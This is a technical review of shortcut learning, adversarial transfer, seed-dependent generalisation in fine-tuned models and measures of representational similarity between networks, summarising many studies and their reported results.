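In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) examined specific features that cause errors, which high error consistency does not reveal. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. For example, classifiers labelled photographs of empty bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Classifiers also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for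 bees. A feeder was clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs.

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for these features in one ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. Such training makes a network's features easier to visualise. For each class, they found the combinations of last-layer units whose contributions to the class score varied most across the training photographs. They then altered a plain grey image to increase one combination at a time. A human labeller marked a combination as spurious if the altered image mainly showed something other than the class and the training photographs that most activated the combination showed the same thing. A second labeller checked the list, leaving 322 features in 233 classes.

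To test other classifiers, they chose 100 of these features and for each one collected 75 photographs that showed the feature but not the class. A classifier's score, called the AUC, is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability on a random photograph of the class than on a random photograph showing only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignored the feature should score close to 1.

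| Classifier | Training data | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 0.912 |
| EVA-G (CLIP) | a merged set of large image collections | 0.919 |

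The features therefore misled networks very different from the one in which Neuhaus and colleagues had found them. Training data also affected the scores. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Pretraining on it raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910, a larger difference than the one between ConvNeXt-L and VOLO-D5 when both were trained only on ImageNet. But even the largest models did not reach 1, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k still relied heavily on shortcuts for a few classes, such as flags for "flagpole" and shopfronts for "bookshop".

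Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if it fooled at least two of four classifiers, one of which was the original ResNet-50, so the features may be less widely shared than the results suggest. We therefore can't infer from the results what fraction of all 322 features would mislead a new network. The scores of ViT-B and VOLO-D5 are better evidence of transfer because neither network was used to select the photographs.

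Neuhaus and colleagues also tested a repair. For each harmful feature in the ResNet-50, they found the direction in another network's last layer that varied most closely with it across the class's training photographs. They then stopped that direction from raising the class score. This improved the AUC of every network in the table, usually with almost no loss of accuracy. VOLO-D5's AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.907, but most of the other networks gained less than 0.02. The improvements show that the other networks were using something related to the ResNet-50's harmful features, though the repair left most of that reliance in place.

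### Photographs chosen because one network failed

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a dataset of photographs selected by a classifier's failures rather than by their features. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers collected unmodified photographs that users had uploaded with tags, ran them through a ResNet-50, and kept only those it misclassified with high confidence. They also removed photographs with several objects, which left 7,500 photographs in 200 classes.

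ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so the informative results are those of other networks. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs in the same classes right, and a network whose errors were independent of ResNet-50's should do about as well on ImageNet-A. But a network trained to resist adversarial changes got 1.68% right, and one trained on images with patches from other images pasted in got 7.3%. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that the models share weaknesses.

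Texture bias does not seem to be the main weakness. Training on images with altered textures, a method meant to make networks rely more on shape, raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. ImageNet-A overstates how often networks fail together, because it includes only photographs that ResNet-50 confidently misclassified and leaves out the many it classified correctly.

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unlikely to be hard for every model. In 2021, Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web. CLIP and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet both got 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, but on ImageNet-A CLIP got 77.1% right and the ResNet-101 only 2.7%. The two models differed in architecture, training method and data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. It does show that a model can match the older networks' accuracy on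 ordinary photographs without sharing most of their failures on ImageNet-A.

### Why adversarial changes carry over

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too slight for people to notice, calculated to make a network misclassify it. Perturbations calculated for one network often fool others with different architectures. *Almost for Free* (2026) found the same for simple image filters across the three networks it tested.

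In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argue that images contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using them. On their account, networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses them for one network tends to reverse them for another.

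In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) made small changes to training images so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified many ordinary images correctly, although nearly all of its training labels looked wrong to people. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that help identify cats and the other classes in ordinary images. The researchers also trained several architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by changes designed for the ResNet-50. This supports the idea that networks share failures because they use the same brittle patterns.

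Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an earlier explanation in 2014 that does not depend on brittle patterns. They argued that networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so the same direction of change tends to fool them all. The two explanations are partly compatible, since brittle patterns could be what makes the functions similar.

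Nakkiran showed in 2019 that the explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues does not account for every adversarial example. He made perturbations that fooled one network but rarely fooled others, and networks trained on the perturbed, relabelled images learned almost nothing that helped them classify ordinary images. Perhaps perturbations that fool many networks exploit real patterns in the data, while the rest exploit quirks of a single network.

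In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues report that the brittle patterns are of little use to models trained by several methods without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of images. They therefore describe the patterns as shortcuts specific to a training method. If so, classifiers trained on labels may share these shortcuts with each other but not with a model trained differently on the same images.

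### Where architectures differ

Some cues work as shortcuts for one architecture but not another. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network trained to tell even digits from odd ones. In the training images, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) can learn to classify digits by the patch's position, and it then fails when the patch is placed at random. A Deep Sets model processes pieces of the image separately and combines the results without regard to their order, so it cannot distinguish the two corners or use the patch to classify digits.

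Murali and colleagues define a harmful cue relative to a particular model and dataset, arguing that a cue does damage only if it is easier for that model to learn than the core feature. In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify pictures of coats and dresses, each with a second picture above it that also predicted the label. When the second picture was a handwritten digit, the network learned to use the digit and classified only 51% of the clothes correctly once the digits were removed. When it was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothes, the network classified 99% correctly without the photograph.

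Different architectures can use the same cue but rely on it to different degrees. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a white patch whose position indicated the class, then tested networks on images with and without it. The patch harmed vision transformers most, multilayer perceptrons less and convolutional networks least, with similar trends on all four datasets. This fits the finding of Scimeca and colleagues that their small residual network had the weakest colour bias.

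The size of these differences depends on the training settings. A high learning rate, which means larger adjustments to the weights at each step, made reliance on the patch much stronger. The study is also only a two-page summary, and it is inconsistent about the role of positional encodings, which mark the position of each piece of an image for a transformer. According to the abstract, transformers without these encodings are especially prone to the shortcut, but according to the results, they are nearly as resistant as convolutional networks.

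Architectures also differ in how many examples they need to learn a rare cue. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few training images of one class and counted how often it raised the predicted probability of that class on test images. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, one to three examples among 50,000 or more were enough for networks to learn it. When the pattern was small and local, only multilayer perceptrons learned it from fewer than 100 examples. A small convolutional network needed slightly more, and ResNets and VGG16 did not learn it. Larger versions of the same architecture behaved much like smaller ones.

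Some of this difference may come from the data, since Yang and colleagues tested the perceptrons on small images of digits and clothes but the ResNets and VGG16 on colour photographs. Their suggested explanation, that networks which react strongly to a few pixels learn small patterns more easily, is also doubtful. The perceptrons learned the small pattern most easily but reacted the least when the researchers blanked out random pixels.

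Even when architectures learn the same shortcut, they may process it in different layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some layers of a network on images with a shortcut and the rest on images without it, to find which layers caused the loss of accuracy. They tested four architectures on watermarks, bird backgrounds and a correlation between gender and hair colour. No single block of layers was responsible. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while deeper ones mostly lost the core feature, but the pattern varied considerably with the dataset and architecture. A repair that targets particular layers in one network may therefore fail in another, even if both make the same mistakes.

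### Architecture or training?

Transformers and convolutional networks also fail differently as pictures get harder. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded distorted pictures by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. They then compared people's errors with those of convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks made errors more like people's than transformers did. Under severe distortion, transformers matched people better than convolutional networks did. The convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero on blurred and noisy pictures.

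Models within each of these three groups resembled people in similar ways, particularly under severe distortion. This suggests that a tester could learn something about a new transformer from older ones. But Xu and colleagues compared each model with people, not with the other models, and two models can be equally unlike people while making different errors. The groups also differed in their training, so architecture may not be the cause.

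Different architectures can perform almost equally well when trained on the same data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well models recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results give no sign that architecture mattered much in this task, though models with similar averages may still have failed on different objects.

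In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared the errors of pairs of image models that differed in training settings, architecture, training method or dataset. The more the training differed, the less correlated the errors were, and differences in training method or dataset reduced the correlation more than differences in architecture alone. Combining two models that each classified about 76.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly raised accuracy to 83.4%, which was possible only because each model was right on many photographs that the other got wrong.

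## How the random seed changes which rule a model learns

Models with the same architecture, training method and dataset can still follow different rules. Retraining with a new seed usually produces almost the same score on ordinary test data, but the score on a diagnostic set can be very different.

### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT, training them further on a specific task. Every copy started with the same pretrained weights, which BERT had learned from general text. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier attached to BERT.

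The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. The training examples came from MNLI, a collection on which a model can do well using shallow rules, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The researchers tested for three of these rules with a diagnostic set called HANS. The table gives the versions' accuracy on pairs for which each rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

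| Rule: a sentence implies... | A pair that the rule gets wrong | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The nurse thanked the pilot → The pilot thanked the nurse | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The nurse near the pilot laughed → The pilot laughed | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it (constituent) | If the nurse slept, the pilot left → The nurse slept | 3% | 13% | 24% |

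All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples and made many of the same mistakes. On average, any two versions gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, which implies an error consistency of at least 0.74. Every version got the same 526 examples wrong, about a third of its errors, although some of those examples may be mislabeled.

The versions differed much more on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in the nurse and pilot example, some versions got every pair wrong and the best got 66% right.

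Although the seed made a large difference to some failures, it had almost no effect on others. All the versions did badly on pairs that contradict the subsequence and constituent rules. None got more than 4% right on pairs with a passive first sentence, such as "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" followed by "The nurse thanked the pilot".

### Underspecified training

D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecified training processes, in which an arbitrary choice such as the seed can decide which of several equally accurate rules a model learns. They found signs of this in image classification, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Using a different seed or changing a similar setting barely affected ordinary accuracy but changed the results of stress tests.

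In their example of a shortcut that the training data favour, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have been based partly on information missing from the picture, so even the most accurate possible classifier would have used the ink. A stress test should lower the scores of all runs together if a shortcut is this useful, but spread them out if training is underspecified.

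By this test, reliance on lexical overlap in HANS looks underspecified by the training data, while the data seem more likely to have caused the other failures. But models trained with different seeds can fail in the same way for other reasons. In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, almost every seed led to the same shortcut, even though a more accurate rule existed, because the shortcut was much easier to learn. The BERT versions also shared their pretrained weights, which may have made some mistakes likely before fine-tuning began.

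### Comparing rules through the weights

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a way to separate some of these rules without using a diagnostic set. They took the same 100 BERT models and blended their weights in pairs. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of models A and B, a blend has the weights

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in A and B. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss L of the blends on ordinary MNLI examples, changing α in steps of 0.1. If the loss rises between the two models, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line between the losses of A and B:

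BH(A, B) = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ].

This formula can miss a barrier if the loss falls first. Suppose A and B both have a loss of 0.50. Along the line between them, the loss drops to 0.30, climbs to 0.45 at the midpoint, drops back to 0.30 and then returns to 0.50. It never exceeds 0.50, so BH is 0, even though a hump of 0.15 separates the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line, or 0.15 in this example.

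Juneja and colleagues then used an algorithm to group the models so that convexity gaps were small within a group and large between groups. This gave groups of 88 and 12 models. The larger group averaged 84.4% on MNLI and the smaller group 83.9%, but on HANS pairs that contradict the lexical overlap rule, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. The researchers conclude that the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

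The models in the larger group made more use of sentence structure, but they were also more likely to take a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. The models in the smaller group made this mistake less often, probably because they had not learned to recognise clauses.

Group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs across the 100 models, based on the reported averages and spreads. Within the larger group, accuracy still had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The gap between two models is a useful clue about whether they follow the same rule, but a tester who knew only a model's group could still be far off about its accuracy.

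To find out whether models change groups, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 BERT models to recognise duplicate questions and compared them at several stages. With further training, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, while those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. This suggests that developers could detect some differences early in fine-tuning, and that training for longer would not remove them. The differences had little effect on this task, though. On a diagnostic set with scrambled word order, the two groups' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged 0.436 and 0.424.

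Models do not always split into separate groups. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, they found no clear groups, and the models did better on the lexical overlap pairs. The groups also largely disappeared for BERT when the researchers trained the small classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one model out of 48 stood apart, and it generalised better than the rest.

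### Image classifiers

Seeds seem to matter less in ordinary image classification. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, he estimated that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points. This rose to 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings, but that is still far below the 12 points for BERT on the lexical overlap pairs.

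The comparison is slightly unfair to BERT, because HANS isolates examples on which specific rules disagree and ImageNet-Sketch does not. Two networks could use different cues and still have similar average accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. The seed made a large difference in a narrower visual task. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical, then tested them on other kinds of object. A CLIP transformer fine-tuned on squiggles was nearly perfect with most seeds but much worse with one of the five. A CLIP ResNet fine-tuned on handwritten characters was much worse with two of the five. No other combination of network and training data showed such a large gap between seeds, and five seeds are too few to estimate how often these failures occur.

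### Runs that settle on opposite rules

The split is clearer when the training data allow exactly two rules. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. "The dog can run" has only one auxiliary verb, so a model can produce "Can the dog run?" by moving either the first auxiliary (the linear rule) or the main one (the hierarchical rule). The rules give different questions for "The dog that has eaten can run". The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Can the dog that has eaten run?", while the linear rule gives "Has the dog that eaten can run?"

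Every question in the training data fit both rules. Other sentences in the data made models more likely to learn one rule or the other, and Zhao and colleagues varied the proportions of these sentences. For each mixture, they trained 80 models that differed only in seed, then tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

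When 10% of those other sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some models scored near 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Increasing this share made the hierarchical rule more likely, but even when all of them favoured it, some models learned the linear rule. When 90% favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the deeper models followed a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed.

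Not every run settles on a rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of task, found that training loss and in-distribution accuracy were similar across seeds and steady over time, but in some runs out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising and falling as training continued. The study attributes these swings to competition between the rules and finds that out-of-distribution accuracy stabilises only in runs that settle on one of them.

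### Do larger models vary less?

Zhao and colleagues also tested two larger language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Because training such models from scratch 80 times would be very expensive, they randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options.

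When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5B runs formed two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. All the 1.5B runs scored around 25% or higher. The 0.5B runs also became consistent with more than 20% MMLU data. The 1.5B runs split in a similar way when the mixture had less MMLU data.

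This is some evidence that larger models need less data before separate runs agree. But the 1.5B models also trained for five passes through the data and the 0.5B models for only two, so size may not explain the whole difference. The runs of each model kept nearly all of its pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike than fully independent runs would be. The experiment also tested a skill rather than a shortcut, and two models that answer in the right format may still choose their answers by different rules.

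Other comparisons of model size give mixed results. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of Pythia language models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the predictions of separate runs became more alike as the models learned how common each word is. They then diverged as the models began to use context, even though every run was improving. Later, the predictions slowly converged again. This happened faster in the larger models and never really happened in the smallest. The largest model tested had only 410 million parameters, and even in models that converged overall, predictions of rare words still depended on the seed.

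Jordan found the opposite pattern when he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. He estimated the standard deviation of accuracy at 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Fine-tuning large BERT models is known to be unstable, so the difference may be due more to the training procedure than to model size.

These experiments don't establish how much frontier models vary. The question-formation results show that greater capacity doesn't necessarily make the choice of rule more uniform across seeds. They also show the risk of studying only one proxy model per size. If the proxy falls in one cluster and the larger model in the other, the difference will look like an effect of scale. However, frontier models learn from far more varied data than these small transformers, and that variety may rule out many of the shortcuts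 that narrow data allows.

### A mistake that recurs in every run

Some wrong preferences appear regardless of the seed. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models sentences such as "Anna and Paul went to the library, and Paul gave a book to". The sensible continuation is Anna, but early in training the models gave a higher probability to Paul, the repeated name.

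The researchers checked nine variants of the 160-million-parameter model. Three had a different seed, three had a different order of training data, and three had different starting weights. At their lowest points, the variants preferred the right name only 14.7% to 36.3% of the time, whereas random guessing would score about 50%. The official models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters also went through a phase of below-chance accuracy, as did OLMo-1B, a model from a different family.

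In the three official Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin traced the mistake to attention heads, components that move information between words. Heads that copy the repeated name became effective earlier in training than a head that suppresses it. Dahiya and Blondin did not repeat this analysis in the nine variants, so the evidence shows only that those variants behave alike, which they could do through different mechanisms. They also do not explain why copying develops first. All nine variants were trained on the same text, in which repeating a recent name may often be a good guess.

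The official models later preferred the right name almost every time. Even at its worst, the wrong preference had little practical effect, because the official 160-million-parameter model's most likely next word was neither name on nearly 99% of the prompts. Still, the same wrong preference emerged in every run, while the model was getting better at predicting text overall.

### Shared candidates, different choices

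These results fit together if separate runs share a small set of candidate rules and the seed helps determine which one a run follows. In question formation, the candidates are the linear and hierarchical rules. In the BERT experiment, they include relying on shared words and relying on clauses. Nearly every run follows the same rule when it is far easier to learn than the others, which makes the shortcut look universal, but runs divide between two rules that are about equally easy to learn.

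The evidence for this picture is uneven. Zhao and colleagues designed their data to allow two rules, so the two clusters they found are unsurprising. The BERT models learned from ordinary sentences, but the fact that an algorithm sorted them into two groups does not prove that exactly two rules exist, particularly when accuracy varies so much within a group. HANS also tests only the rules its creators thought of.

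If this picture is right, knowing the candidate rules helps a tester decide what to look for in a new model, but not predict what it will do. Suppose a tester has studied one of the 100 BERT models and wants to predict how another will behave. With groups of 88 and 12, two models chosen at random belong to the same group about 79% of the time. With two equal groups, the figure would be about 50%, and studying the first model would reveal almost nothing about which rule the second follows. It would be better to study many runs and estimate how often each rule appears. That would still give only a probability, and the tester would have to test the new model to find out which rule it had learned.

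### When the choice is stable

The choice of rule is probably most stable across seeds when one cue is much easier to learn than the rest, as colour was in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments. Training data can widen or narrow this gap between cues. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts altered to strengthen, weaken or reverse a grammatical preference. The preference shifted in the predicted direction in all five seeds, and only the size of the shift varied. But changing the proportions of the training data isn't always enough to determine the rule, since some question-formation runs learned the linear rule from entirely hierarchical data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those data may have lacked variety.

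Starting from the same pretrained model removes one source of variation, but the BERT results show that much can remain. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if each run also repeated the pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with small transformers. They pretrained 278 models on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the seed, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The fine-tuning examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test examples did.

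The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and after fine-tuning, the typical model answered 89% of ordinary questions correctly. On the mixed questions, however, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models again with fourteen seeds each, the results varied much less, except for models on the border between success and failure. A good pretraining run depended on the particular combination of starting weights and data order, not on either alone.

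Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the word predictions of a good one. This raised the agreement between their top predictions and the good model's from 81% to 83–84%, but their accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at about 7%. Two models can therefore make similar predictions before fine-tuning and still respond to it differently.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that larger fine-tuned models are rarely compared across several seeds because each run is expensive. The available results suggest that average scores are often stable. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports typically negligible differences across three seeds for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fine-tuned on 30 tasks. Changing the seed also changed the sample of training examples. But these are ordinary task scores, which were also similar across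 the 100 BERT models.

Safety behaviour is a more relevant test, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the effect was less predictable. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

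## Whether similar internal representations imply shared shortcuts

Diagnostic sets can reveal only shortcuts that someone already suspects. Comparing models' internal activity might get around this limit. If two networks represent inputs in nearly the same way, they may also rely on the same features, including ones nobody has thought to test.

Universality is the idea that independently trained networks learn the same features. It can hold to varying degrees, since a feature may appear in nearly every network or in only one. The claim is mainly about which features networks encode, not which ones they use.

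### Matching neurons across networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks much like AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of new photographs correctly. To compare two networks, they recorded each unit's responses to thousands of photographs, then correlated them with the responses of every unit in the same layer of the other network.

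They paired the units in two ways. The lenient method matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if several units shared the same one. The strict method matched units one to one to maximise the total correlation. In the first layer, correlations under the lenient method ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The networks therefore shared some features, but each also had features with no close counterpart in the other. On average, the networks were most alike in the first layer and least alike in the fourth.

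The two methods usually produced the same pairs, but where they differed, the strict method's pairs were often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because networks devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, the strict method pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit, although both networks may hold the same information about faces.

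Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for matching groups of neurons in different networks. They treated each neuron's responses to a set of inputs as a vector. Two groups match if every vector in either group is close to some weighted sum of the vectors in the other. This is a natural criterion because the next layer works with weighted sums of neurons, so it could extract the same information from either group. In networks that differed only in their starting weights, most convolutional layers had little in common by this measure.

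The criterion is strict, though. The search starts with all the neurons in both layers and removes any that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reproduce. Each removal leaves fewer neurons to reproduce the rest, so removing a few unusual neurons can cause others to be removed. The result shows that the layers are not near-copies, but they could still share a good deal of information.

### Two similarity scores

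Most later studies compare whole layers and summarise the comparison in one number. A common choice is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Let X and Y contain two models' representations of the same n inputs, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Another way to calculate it is to list, for each model, how similar its representations of every pair of inputs are, and then take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. CKA is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. The two models need not have the same number of neurons, and nobody has to match the neurons up.

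Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) ignores distances and asks only which inputs are close together. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k inputs nearest to input i in models A and B, then

mKNN = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common.

Suppose digit classifier A, which answers by colour, represents each digit as a point on a plane. Red and green digits are 2 units apart along one axis, and threes and eights are 1 unit apart along the other. Classifier C, which answers by shape, places red and green digits 1 unit apart and threes and eights 2 units apart.

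| Digit | Nearest in A | Second nearest in A | Nearest in C | Second nearest in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red three | red eight | green three | green three | red eight |
| Red eight | red three | green eight | green eight | red three |
| Green three | green eight | red three | red three | green eight |
| Green eight | green three | red eight | red eight | green three |

The models share no nearest neighbours at k = 1, so mKNN is 0, but they share all of them at k = 2, so mKNN is 1. Their CKA is 8/17, or about 0.47. All three scores are correct, so a similarity score means little unless we know which aspect of the representations it compares and at what scale.

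### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. Their main evidence came from giving pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable the language model, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision model represented as similar.

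Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that bigger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For unrelated random representations with d numbers for each of n inputs, CKA is roughly proportional to d/n, so wider models look more alike by chance. The chance level of mKNN, which compares each input's k nearest neighbours, is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from.

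To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs so that the pictures no longer go with their captions, then find the highest score again. They repeat this many times and set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed no more than 5% of the time. If the real score is s, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if s is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on the overall arrangement of their inputs.

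### Rival explanations

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global score that ignores distances. It links all the inputs in each model's representation by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them, and measures the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score also generally rose with model capacity. The paper concludes that models converge in which inputs they relate to each other, both locally and globally, but much less in the distances between them.

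To test whether models agree on distances, the researchers weight each shared link by exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t), where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. The upward trend flattened as the tolerance shrank. But at their "moderate" setting of t = 0.01, a 1% difference in length reduces the weight from 1 to 0.37, so the trend could flatten even if larger models agreed approximately on distances.

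*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenges several of these conclusions. It arranges the tests of similarity by strength. Two models that pass a strong test, such as having all their distances in the same order, must also pass weaker ones, such as having the same neighbours. The tests form a lattice, in which some are neither stronger nor weaker than each other. For instance, two models can share a spanning tree without sharing neighbourhoods, and vice versa. Studies that seem to contradict each other may have applied different tests.

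A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models that Shi and colleagues examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, so the spanning-tree score mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but larger models were not shown to share more of them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that mKNN between vision and language models falls sharply on much larger sets of inputs unless k grows in proportion, and concludes that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues found a similar fall with k = 10, from a median of 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384, but they attribute at least part of it to a change in what the score measures. As a collection grows, an image's ten nearest neighbours become more like it, so the models have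 to agree on finer distinctions.

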